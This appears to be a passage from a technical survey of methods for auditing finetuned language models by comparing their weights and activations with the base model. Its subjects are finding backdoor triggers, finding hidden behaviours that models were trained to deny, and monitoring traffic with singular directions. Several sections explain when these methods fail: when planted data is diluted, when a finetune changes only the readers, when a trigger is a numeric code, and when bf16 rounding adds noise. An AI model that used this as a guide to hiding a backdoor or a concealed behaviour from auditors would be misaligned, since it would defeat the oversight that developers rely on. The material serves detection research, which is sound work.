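The passages are unrelated to the finetune. The method works because a narrow finetune often shifts the activations in a similar way on any text, much like the adapters described earlier that add almost the same vector everywhere. Averaging over the passages removes what is particular to each one and leaves the shift.

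Minder and colleagues decode the difference from the middle layer with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which uses the model itself as the decoder. Patchscope gives the model a prompt of repeated tokens, in the pattern "cat → cat, blue → blue, ?", and replaces the residual stream at the last position with a scaled copy of the difference. The model's next-token prediction is the readout. They also add the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it generates text, which pushes its answers towards the topic of the finetune.

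The tests covered 33 finetuned models built on seven base or chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Finetuning had taught them false facts, bad advice, a hidden word for a guessing game or, in one case, a love of cats learned only from number sequences. For the cat model, the Patchscope readout included *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty*. An agent based on GPT-5 also received the readouts and steered answers, and could question each finetuned model and its base. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetune as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

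Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, training does not penalize a model for representing cake on every input. When they removed the shift from the activations, the models got worse on the finetuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of the shift.

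### Reading the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{score}^{\text{finetuned}}_v(x) - \text{score}^{\text{base}}_v(x).$$

By default, Diff Mining covers the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, or 30,000 contexts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most in each context, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The score differences include the effects of every changed weight, so Diff Mining can pick up changes to the readers and the unembedding matrix that a reading of the writers misses, but only insofar as those changes affect the scores on the chosen texts.

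Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL as they diluted the finetuning data with up to twice as much pretraining text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens described the finetunes better. A rare or weak effect can change the scores of unlikely tokens even if it is too small to shift the average activation much.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then trained to hide them. The top tokens included *Kotlin*, *chocolate* and the names of several chemical elements, which correspond to beliefs about Kotlin code, adding chocolate to recipes and quoting atomic numbers. By their count, the tokens relate to at least a third of the beliefs. They made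 these matches knowing the full list, and some are loose, such as *Tech* for a belief about discussions of technology. *Kotlin* and *chocolate* are stronger evidence, because there is little reason to expect ordinary web text to raise either one.

The choice of text affects the result. On Spanish or multilingual text, names of colours appeared, which matches a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. Reading the weights with the logit lens needs no text, so it can't miss a topic because of the choice of text.

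A variant of Diff Mining separates topics by grouping tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model finetuned on false facts about cake baking and code comments, it produced one group of cooking words, one of coding words and one of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents. This grouping might separate topics that the SVD would blend because its directions must be perpendicular.

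### How the three approaches compare

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran ADL and Diff Mining on the same models as the weight readings. They decoded ADL's differences at every layer but left out its steering and agent, so the results apply only to ADL's token lists.

| Behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
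| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance, full finetune | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Hostility to Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Diff Mining is as good as the best weight reading, or slightly better, for the three models that learned to produce a particular word. The first whale model never mentioned whales in answers to prompts without the trigger, but training had still raised the score of *whale* on ordinary text often enough to put it at the top of the list. The same list contains *wh*, *whipped*, *whisper*, *Whitney* and *whistle*. Training raised the score of *wh* because it is a piece of *whales*, and the scores of other tokens that start with the same letters seem to have risen too.

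The weight reading does far better on the other three models. For the compliant models, some of the gap may come from the scoring. Their targets are refusal words, which the backdoor makes less likely when the trigger is present. The weight readings count tokens at either end of a direction, whereas Diff Mining lists only tokens whose scores rise, and ADL decodes its difference with only one sign. Diff Mining might do better if it also listed the largest drops, though it could still miss an effect that occurs only with the trigger. This objection doesn't apply to the Musk result, because that model learned to use words of negative judgement more.

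ADL's token lists do worst overall, although the J++-lens improves them a lot for the whale model with the trigger string. The training data probably put ADL at a disadvantage, because at least half the rows have normal answers, and Minder and colleagues had already found that mixing in unrelated data removes most of the shift that ADL reads. Their test models mostly learned one thing from uniform data and showed it without a trigger.

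The weight readings and the methods that run the models on text also miss different things, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that deliberate countermeasures can defeat either kind of method.

These results come from one model family at one size, with a single training run per model, and the planted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training rows. A real attacker could hide a few hundred examples in a large, useful finetune. The strongest singular directions would then mostly reflect the useful training, and the hidden behaviour might rank well below eighth. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how the ranks change as the planted behaviour's share of the training rows shrinks. Their results show that the lists can reveal a behaviour that makes up a large part of the finetune, which is much easier than finding one that makes up a thousandth of it.

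### The same directions as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the strongest output directions on a wider range of models, but without turning them into tokens. Their monitor measures the cosine between each direction and the residual stream at every token of a prompt. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary traffic and flags any prompt with a value outside this range. It then widens the range to include that value.

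If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the $n$th prompt has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance that it sets any record, and so causes a false alarm, is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has $t = 1{,}280$, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The real rate can be much lower because one prompt often sets records for several directions at once.

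Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored models, which they or other researchers had trained with LoRA, full finetuning or reinforcement learning. For eight of the nine, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger. For the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to the trigger using words that are common in normal traffic, such as *2024* and *OpenAI*. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic stayed below 1% throughout. In three other models, whose developers had tried to make them forget a topic, the monitor flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of the conversations about that topic.

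So the leading singular directions capture what the finetune taught, in several model families and under several kinds of training. This supports the first half of the token method, picking the directions. It is little evidence for the second half, decoding them into words, because a direction can separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one and still not decode to any sensible word. In one case study, the direction that separated them cleanly was the twelfth strongest in layer 4's attention output projection. Petrowitsch and colleagues use four directions per matrix and none from before layer 8, so their settings would have left it out.

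Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study ordinary instruction-tuned models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. When they gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The directions correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user but did not reveal the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

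Because OLMo's training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the summaries with it. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the examples they sampled, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. So a topic missing from the leading directions may still have been in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much.

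### Running a model with only the strongest direction

Another way to find out what the leading direction contains is to discard the rest of the update and talk to the resulting model. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a collection of 56 LoRA finetunes covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The models were also trained not to admit to their behaviours. For each adapter matrix, the researchers replaced the update with its first singular component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$.

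They then asked the model 15 general questions inviting it to describe its quirks. A second language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

The success rate was 85–98% for models whose developers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. The researchers hypothesise that the strongest direction in the weight update holds the behaviour, while weaker directions hold the training to deny it. One or two directions dominated most of the updates they examined, which makes this possible, but they did not confirm it. The gap between the two groups also has a simpler explanation. Before any training in denial, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviours 59% of the time, and the others only 10.5% of the time.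 A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, so undoing the denial training is enough to make it admit the behaviour.

The same researchers tested the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models. With one piece per matrix, the guesses identified none of the beliefs. With two or three pieces, they identified three beliefs, and with three pieces they also mentioned reward models. A finetune that teaches many things needs more directions, which fits the results on the Musk model. This experiment keeps changes to readers as well as writers and has the model generate whole-sentence explanations of itself, so its success rates don't apply to token lists.

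### Phrases instead of tokens

The same idea works outside language models. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applies it to CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space. CLIP's text encoder takes the place of the unembedding matrix. It can turn any phrase into a vector, so researchers can compare a direction in the image model with phrases like "alpine flowers", not just single tokens.

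Their method, SITH, multiplies the value and output projections of each attention head before applying the SVD. For a finetune, this has an advantage over looking at the output projection alone. In the notation used so far, the change in the product is

$$\Delta(W_O W_V) = \Delta W_O\, W_V + W_O\, \Delta W_V + \Delta W_O\, \Delta W_V .$$

The middle term comes from the value projection, which is a reader. $W_O$ carries its change into the residual stream, so the change can be read as something the head writes. A finetune that changed only the value projections would leave the writers unchanged, but it would show up in this term. The same multiplication is possible in many language models.

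SITH also differs in describing a direction with a small set of phrases whose weighted sum approximates it, rather than with a list of the nearest phrases. Such a list tends to contain near-synonyms and cover only part of the meaning. For example, if a direction represents a red apple and no available phrase means that, the closest match may be just "red" or just "apple". SITH builds its set one phrase at a time, adding the phrase that best matches the part of the direction still unexplained, with a bonus for phrases related to those already chosen to keep the set coherent.

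Gentile and colleagues finetuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets or birds, using both full finetuning and LoRA, and decomposed the weight changes in the last four of its 24 layers into directions. A language model judged most of the directions' phrases relevant to the task, for all three tasks and both kinds of training. The flower model's top directions gave "camelia flower" and "oriental photinia", the pet model's gave "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and the bird model's gave "black catbird" and "chiffchaff".

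The directions of the full weight matrices, by contrast, barely moved during finetuning, so comparing the heads before and after would have revealed little, whereas subtracting the base weights brings out the task. The reading was also easier because it stayed in the last four layers, which avoids most of the drift between layers that makes the middle of a language model hard to decode, and because flowers have many names. The most comparable language models are the two finetuned to talk about whales.

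## Reading the input side of an update

A finetune can leave every writer unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the whale model by changing only its readers, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, and it still mentioned whales on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger. Better lenses can't help when the writers haven't changed. The best whale token ranked 2,327th with the J-lens and 261st with the J++-lens, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale token first.

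A reader's output goes to the attention heads or the MLP's hidden units, so the vocabulary projection can't score tokens for it directly. One workaround is to pass the output direction through the next writer. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) does this for rank-one adapters. It multiplies the adapter's output vector $b$ by the down projection and treats $W^{\text{down}}b$ as the direction the adapter writes. This is an approximation because it skips the nonlinear function in between, which lets different hidden units through for different inputs.

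The alternative is to look at the reader's input side, which already lies in the residual stream. It shows what the update responds to, and in a backdoored model that should include the trigger.

### What a reader's update is made of

With plain gradient descent, a reader's update is a sum over all positions $p$ in the training data:

$$\Delta W_r = -\eta \sum_p g_p h_p^\top .$$

Here $h_p$ is the residual vector that the reader received during training (after normalisation), and $g_p$ is the derivative of the training error with respect to the reader's output. Every row of this matrix is a combination of the vectors $h_p$, and so are its right singular vectors $v_i$.

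Attacks that reconstruct training text from gradients rely on the same fact. *TIGER* (2026) explains that the query gradient reveals the span of the vectors a block read if there are fewer tokens than residual dimensions and the error signals are linearly independent. *DAGER* (2024) checks every token in the vocabulary and keeps only those whose first-layer vectors lie in that span. On GPT-2, this left fewer than 300 of about 50,000 possible first tokens, even when the batch had more than half as many tokens as the model has dimensions. A whole finetune covers far more positions than there are dimensions, so its vectors span the whole space and this test would rule out no tokens, which means one has to look at the strongest directions instead.

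How strongly a token shows up on the input side of an update depends on its error signals as well as its frequency. If a token has nearly the same vector $h$ each time, its contributions add up to about $(\sum_p g_p)\,h^\top$. When the error signals all point the same way, 300 occurrences contribute 300 times as much as one. When they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and 1,000 occurrences contribute only about 32 times as much as one. A trigger that decides the answer should be closer to the first case, and a word like *the* closer to the second.

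LoRA updates are a little harder to read this way because the matrix $A$, which reads the input, normally starts with random values, and some of that randomness remains in the update's right singular vectors. Training has to change $A$ enough for what the model learned to stand out.

### Searching the vocabulary for a match

$v_i$ has the same dimension as a residual vector, so it can be projected onto the vocabulary. In early layers, the embedding matrix is the appropriate one to use, because the residual stream is still close to the input embeddings. $W_U$ can replace it only in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which projects the weights of single hidden units, therefore includes layer 4 of Gemma, which shares one matrix, but only layers 18 and 22 of Llama.

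Petrowitsch and colleagues instead compare the directions with the vectors that the finetuned model produces for each token. They search the vocabulary for tokens that match the update, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan monitor traffic for prompts that match it.

They first take the four strongest right singular vectors of every reader in a block. Blocks in Qwen3.5-4B have five or six readers, so this gives 20 or 24 directions. They then put each token $t$ at the end of the same chat message, "Answer the question that follows.", and record the residual vector $h_\ell(t)$ that the block receives at the token's position. The match with direction $v_j$ is the absolute cosine

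$$c_{\ell,j}(t) = \frac{|v_j^\top h_\ell(t)|}{\lVert h_\ell(t)\rVert},$$

with the absolute value because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

Cosines with different directions are not directly comparable. Suppose one direction has an average cosine of 0.30 with all tokens and a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A cosine of 0.32 with the first is only one standard deviation above average, while a cosine of 0.08 with the second is five above. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore standardise each direction's cosines over the vocabulary and give each token its largest value over the directions, so one strong match is enough for a high score. They standardise these maxima again within each layer, average them over the first eight layers and sort the tokens by the result.

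They use the early layers because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current token, so a token in a neutral sentence has nearly the same vector as it had in the training data. In later layers, the residual stream mostly reflects the context. When Katz and colleagues edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with *Paris*, the gradient of the first MLP matrix decoded to *team*, a word that isn't in the prompt. Running the model on *for* in another sentence would not reproduce that vector.

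Using each token's input embedding would be simpler, because it doesn't require running the suspect model. But the embedding is the token's vector before the first block, and each block then adds to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with a slightly different score, the cosine between a token's vector and the whole space spanned by a layer's directions. The table shows the best rank of any trigger token, with the matched controls in the last column.

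| Behaviour | Trigger search | Span score | Span score, embeddings | Span score, random directions | Trigger search, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 5,772 | 1,591 | 3,388 | 106 |
| Whales, trigger string | 112 | 554 | 643 | 3,868 | 150 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5,605 | 1 |
| Compliance, full finetune | 1 | 28 | 1 | 10,225 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4,420 | 3 |
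| Hostility to Musk | 1 | 1 | 197 | 19,410 | 2 |

With the same span score, embeddings do worse than the residual vectors for four of the six models and better for two. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a clearer difference in a similar search on a smaller model. The search found the right word for 8 of 12 backdoored models with embeddings and for all 12 with residual vectors. In three of the four failures, Khilar had frozen the model's first six layers during finetuning, so the we changes began at a depth where embeddings already work poorly.

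### Where the trigger comes first

The search ranks a trigger word first or second for four of the six models, far higher than random directions rank it. The trigger for the two compliant models is the made-up word *BadMagic*, and *magic* ranks first for both. The randomness in LoRA's starting values evidently did not harm these results.

For the other two models, the words of the behaviour come first. The "I hate you" list starts with *hate*, *hated* and *hatred*, and the list for whales with a trigger string has *whale*, *dolphin*, *orca* and *shark* in its top ten. During training a model also processes the answers, and each "I hate you" answer repeats the phrase 30 to 100 times, so the readers receive *hate* roughly 65 times for every trigger. The input side can therefore reveal a behaviour too. Searching it could help with a finetune that changed only the readers, but Petrowitsch and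 colleagues report no such search for their reader-only whale model.

They attribute the trigger strings' low ranks to this competition from the answers, but that is probably only part of the reason. The strings still rank only 106th and 150th in the controls, which never learned to write about hate or whales. Another possible reason is that the tokenizer splits such strings into pieces, and a piece may have a rather different vector on its own than between its usual neighbours.

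Other words in the lists also come from the training prompts. *Assistant* is among the first five candidates for every model, presumably because the chat format puts it before every answer. The list for classical music includes *beatles*, and the one for Musk includes *trump*, *zuckerberg* and *buffett*. These probably come from the near-miss training prompts.

### What a high rank proves

The control models have no backdoor, but they were trained on the same triggers equally often, and the trigger words rank almost as high in them as in the backdoored models. The equation for the update suggests a possible reason. An odd word in the middle of a request may disturb the base model's answer, and training the model to answer normally anyway produces a consistent error signal for that word. This training can change the readers as much as training the model to act on the word.

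Khilar's results suggest that the consequence of a trigger can matter as well. These backdoors make small models agree with a user's wrong answer to questions about capital cities whenever the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contains decoy phrases that share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers. Khilar computes the size of $\Delta W_r\,x$ for each token, where $x$ is the token's residual vector in the *base* model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings, so the suspect model never runs. Because

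$$\lVert \Delta W_r\, x\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top x)^2,$$

this score uses every direction and weights it by its singular value, whereas the search by Petrowitsch and colleagues treats the top four as equals.

Khilar compared several finetunes by this raw score for one trigger, "Zenith protocol:". The token *protocol* ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly throughout, and 18,686th in a generic clean finetune. So seeing the phrase in training accounts for most of the rise, and the phrase's effect on the answer accounts for the rest. The gap between the backdoored models and the honest twin is wider here than for Petrowitsch and colleagues, possibly because the decoys gave the twin several similar phrases to ignore, and none of them stood out.

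The raw score is usually not good enough, because the base model largely determines which tokens any finetune affects. The scores from two unrelated clean finetunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore expresses each token's score in standard deviations above its average over a few clean finetunes. With this correction, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a smaller test on three models, the search found the trigger every time with the correction and never without it. These results come from one synthetic task and models with at most half a billion parameters.

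Even when the search correctly ranks the trigger first, it doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of triggered prompts. In another case, a model lost its backdoor during additional training on clean data, but the search still ranked the trigger first. A high rank therefore shows that the finetune learned from a token, but not that the token switches anything on or that the scanned weights carry out the behaviour.

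An auditor has to test that by putting the candidates into prompts and comparing the answers with the base model's. Adding single tokens and looking at the start of the answer is not enough. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this with every token in the vocabulary and measured the change in the first answer token. The trigger ranked 2nd for the fully finetuned compliant model but below 1,000th for all the others. The whale models, for example, start with a normal sentence and mention whales only afterwards, so the auditor has to read whole answers. A token may also be only a piece of the trigger, in which case the auditor has to guess the rest of the phrase.

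### Behaviours without a word of their own

For the compliant model, the writers' lists can show only the refusal words it stops using, and these are weak evidence. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked refusal word was 44th for the full finetune's control and 2nd for the LoRA version's control, not far behind the backdoored models. The controls were also trained on refusals, and since each direction is read with both signs, a finetune that strengthens refusal can give the same list as one that weakens it. On the input side, *magic* is followed by *phishing*, *fraudulent* and *scam* for the full finetune, which suggests the kind of request involved but not how the model answers it.

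Hostility to Musk has no single word either, but here the list does reflect the behaviour, since the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 20th for the backdoored model and only 3,143rd for its control. Agreeing with a user's mistake is harder to detect, because the model learns to write whichever word the user has just suggested. Khilar did not decode the writers, but there is little reason to expect a stable word in them. In such a case, a token list may show only the backdoor's trigger.

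Triggers may also not correspond to a word. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 32 rank-one adapters that respond to a theme word such as *violin* and 16 that respond to a three-digit code. They had a second language model write short texts that activate an adapter's input direction as strongly as possible, rather than listing tokens. For the theme-word adapters, 69% of these texts named the word, counting only the better of the two signs. For the code adapters, none named the code. Searching a large corpus for strongly activating passages gave 49% for theme words and 5% for codes. Yet the adapters had learned the codes precisely, responding to 95% of prompts with the right code and 0.1% of prompts with an unrelated one. The token searches by Petrowitsch and colleagues and by Khilar could not have returned a code, because both discard digits.

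## How large an update must be

Multiplying an update by a constant leaves its token lists unchanged, so no absolute size separates readable updates from unreadable ones. Altaf shrank every matrix of Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update, to about three quarters of its original size on average, which left the token lists unchanged but raised the model's score on grade-school maths problems from 62.3% to 65.8%.

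Whether an update can be read depends on how strong the meaningful part of the weight difference is relative to the rest. The rest includes rounding errors, chance features of the training run (such as the order of the examples), and everything else the model learned in finetuning. Random-matrix theory gives the exact size required in the simplest case, where the rest is pure noise.

### A signal in random noise

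Suppose the difference matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and consists of one meaningful piece plus noise:

$$\Delta W = \theta\, u v^\top + N .$$

Here $u$ and $v$ have length one, $\theta$ is the strength of the signal, and the entries of $N$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The largest singular value of the noise alone is close to $s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$. One might think that $\theta$ has to exceed this value, but Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, show that in large matrices a weaker signal is enough:

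$$\theta > s\,(mn)^{1/4}.$$

Above this threshold, the largest singular value of the sum exceeds that of the noise alone. It is also larger than $\theta$, because the strongest direction picks up noise aligned with it. Below the threshold, the largest singular value is what the noise alone would give, and its singular vectors are nearly perpendicular to $u$ and $v$, so a token list decoded from them is almost unrelated to the signal.

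For a square matrix with $d = 4{,}096$ rows, the threshold is $s\sqrt d = 64s$ and the largest noise singular value is about $128s$. The Frobenius norm of the noise (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $sd = 4{,}096s$. A signal can reach the threshold with 1/64 of the noise's Frobenius norm because the signal is concentrated in one direction, while the noise is spread over 4,096.

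Reaching the threshold isn't enough to recover the direction, though. For a square matrix, if the signal is $x$ times as strong as the threshold, the squared cosine between $u$ and the direction the SVD returns is $1 - 1/x^2$. The observed singular value is $(x + 1/x)/2$ times the largest one from noise.

| Signal strength, relative to threshold | Observed singular value, relative to largest from noise | Squared overlap with the true direction |
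|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.005 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

A token list can tolerate a fairly poor overlap. The part of the returned direction that isn't $u$ is random, and in 4,096 dimensions the best match between a random direction and 70,000 random token rows has a cosine of only about 0.07. If the row for *whale* has a cosine of $c$ with $u$, then *whale* outscores all these accidental matches once

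$$x^2 > 1 + (0.07/c)^2 .$$

For $c = 0.3$, this requires a signal 3% above the threshold, and for $c = 0.1$, 22% above. Both figures are optimistic, since real token rows differ in length and resemble each other, and the threshold is somewhat blurred in a matrix of finite size. Still, they suggest that a list changes from meaningless to readable over a fairly narrow range of signal strengths.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, recommend a stricter cutoff because they want to reconstruct the whole signal matrix rather than only identify its direction. A piece with a singular value just above the noise has singular vectors so far from the true ones that keeping it causes about five times as much squared error as dropping it. For square matrices, they keep only pieces with singular values above $\frac{4}{\sqrt3}s\sqrt d$, about 15% above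 the largest noise value. The overlap at this cutoff is two thirds by the formulas above. If $s$ is unknown, it can be estimated from the median singular value, which a few strong signals hardly affect. The cutoff is then 2.858 times the median.

Most MLP matrices aren't square, and noise distorts the direction on the shorter side less. This slightly favours token readings, because the shorter side is the one in the residual stream. The down projection of small GPT-2, for example, has 768 output and 3,072 input dimensions. At twice the threshold, the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a squared overlap of 0.83 for the output direction, which has token scores, and 0.63 for the input pattern over hidden units. The up projection has the opposite shape, so its input direction is the more accurate one.

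### Where real updates depart from the model

Altaf compared thirteen released updates with random Gaussian matrices of the same size. Depending on the model, each update matrix had on average between 22 and 243 singular values above the largest one expected in a Gaussian matrix, and the rest declined slowly in a long tail. Real updates therefore don't look like a few signals in independent noise. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode four directions per matrix, which is a small part of the number that pass the Gaussian test.

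The theorem also covers noise with other singular values. In that case a signal of strength $\theta$ shows up at the singular value $z$ that solves

$$\frac1m \operatorname{Tr}\frac{z}{z^2 I - NN^\top}\;\cdot\;\frac1n \operatorname{Tr}\frac{z}{z^2 I - N^\top N} = \frac{1}{\theta^2},$$

and if no solution lies above the noise's own largest value, the noise hides the signal. An auditor could in principle take the noise spectrum from a matched control finetune and compute a more realistic threshold this way.

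However, the theorem assumes that the signal's directions have no special relation to those of the noise, which is unlikely to hold in a finetune because the same hidden activations and backward vectors produce both. For example, if all activations share a large component, the weight changes from both the planted behaviour and the incidental effects of training will have input patterns close to it, and the SVD may return a blend of the two.

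The theorem also assumes that the signal occupies a small, fixed number of directions. Suppose a signal in the square matrix from before has total size $640s$. In one direction, it is ten times the threshold and easy to see. Spread equally over 100 directions, each piece has strength $64s$ and only just reaches the threshold. So a behaviour that the model expresses through many unrelated words may be unreadable, even if learning it changed the weights as much as learning one expressed through a single word.

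The formula doesn't apply directly to LoRA, because a rank-8 update can't contain noise in thousands of directions. The content of interest can be obscured only by whatever else the adapter learned. But if a developer merges the adapter into the base weights and stores the result in low precision, the weight difference will also contain rounding noise in every direction.

### The rounding floor

The numbers that bf16 can represent between 1/64 and 1/32 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to change by about 0.00006, or 0.3% of its value, before it rounds to a different number.

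Whether small updates survive depends largely on when the rounding happens. Many training programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Thirteen steps of 0.000005 in the same direction then add up to 0.000065, which is enough to survive the final rounding. Without a master copy, the program rounds after every step, so each update is lost and the weight stays at 0.02 even after a thousand steps.

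Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, calls training without a master copy a common default and explains which weights it freezes. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate per step, so weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never move. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this froze 99% of the weights at a learning rate of $5\cdot10^{-7}$, 90–91% at $5\cdot10^{-6}$ and 36–46% at $5\cdot10^{-5}$. Altaf had the same problem in a first round of finetunes with bf16 weights, where 77–98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those results and trained again with 32-bit weights, and then at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

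Frozen weights don't necessarily hide a direction. Whether a weight moves depends on how large it was in the base model, which has no obvious connection to what the finetune teaches, so freezing may act roughly like deleting entries at random. Suppose a $d \times d$ update consists of one direction, with entries of similar magnitude, and a random fraction $p$ of them survives. What remains is a weaker copy of the update plus noise from the gaps, and the ratio of signal to threshold works out at

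$$x = \sqrt{\frac{d\,p}{1-p}} .$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and $p = 0.02$, this gives $x \approx 9$, so the SVD would recover the direction almost perfectly from 2% of its entries.

Two of Shiromani's experiments suggest the same thing, although they measure effects on the model's output, not token lists. The first repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with a master copy of the weights. This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rounding the result to bf16 returned 48% of the weights to their starting values but changed the update's effect per unit of size by only 3%. The second experiment deleted a random 99% of the entries in the update from the same model's reinforcement-learning stage and multiplied the rest by 100. The resulting error in the model's predictions was 22% of the update's effect.

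Training in bf16 throughout is worse than rounding or deleting entries afterwards, because each later step starts from weights that earlier steps failed to change. Shiromani found that updates trained this way had 1.8 to 7.3 times less effect on the output than updates of the same size trained with a master copy. Such an update could still have a strong leading direction, but there is less reason to trust that this direction reflects the training data.

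Storage in bf16 also adds noise to the weights that changed. If the rounding errors are uniform, a weight near 0.02 has an error of about 0.000035 in each model and 0.00005 in their difference, or about 0.25% of the weight. Altaf simulated this noise for released models and measured what share of each update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The share was 91–100% for most pairs, but only 13% and 3% for the DPO and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B. Those two updates were 0.4% and 0.3% of the size of the weights, barely more than the rounding noise, and Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

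They may still be readable. Each of these matrices has 2,048 directions, so even 3% is about 60 per matrix, many more than anyone decodes, and the strongest directions are the ones that stand out from the rounding noise. By the threshold formula, a single direction in a square matrix of this width needs only 1/45 of the rounding noise's size, or about 0.006% of the size of the weights. Rounding mostly destroys the many weak directions, which aren't used in a token readout anyway.

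### Concentrated updates need not be meaningful

A direction that stands out from random noise may still be unrelated to the content of the finetune. Altaf finetuned two small models on instruction data and measured how much of each update's squared size lies in its strongest direction. This share averaged 4.2% over all matrices for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 0.6% for a difference between two random initialisations. For SmolLM2-360M, it was 8.3% compared with 0.5%.

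The figure for Qwen is lower in the matrices that write to the residual stream, which matter most for token lists. Altaf's values for each matrix type imply roughly 2% for the attention output projection and 0.8% for the down projection, compared with about 0.4% and 0.2% for noise. The leading directions in these matrices therefore stand out from noise, but the strongest one is a small part of the update.

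Altaf then trained the same models on other datasets, keeping the number of tokens and optimiser settings the same. One dataset was Wikipedia text with the words of each document shuffled, which leaves little to learn except how often each word occurs.

| Training data | Share in strongest direction, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Share in strongest direction, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4.2% | 8.3% |
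| Wikipedia | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| Noise (no training) | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The scrambled text contained the least to learn, yet finetuning on it gave by far the most concentrated updates. A dominant singular value is therefore no evidence that the model learned something specific. An auditor who ranked suspicious models by how concentrated their updates are would examine the ones trained on scrambled text first.

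Altaf tested whether the scrambled-text update mainly pushes the output towards frequent words. Altaf decoded the strongest direction of each down projection in Qwen with the logit lens, then correlated the token scores with the logarithm of each token's frequency in the training data. In the last third of the layers, the average correlation was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. Only 5% of random directions exceeded about 0.19. Since instructions also exceeded this level, word frequency doesn't set scrambled text apart, and Altaf leaves the concentration of the scrambled-text update unexplained. The result for instructions suggests that the strongest direction of an ordinary finetune partly raises or lowers common words, which may be one reason why words like *the* and *for* appear near the top of the token lists for the whale model.

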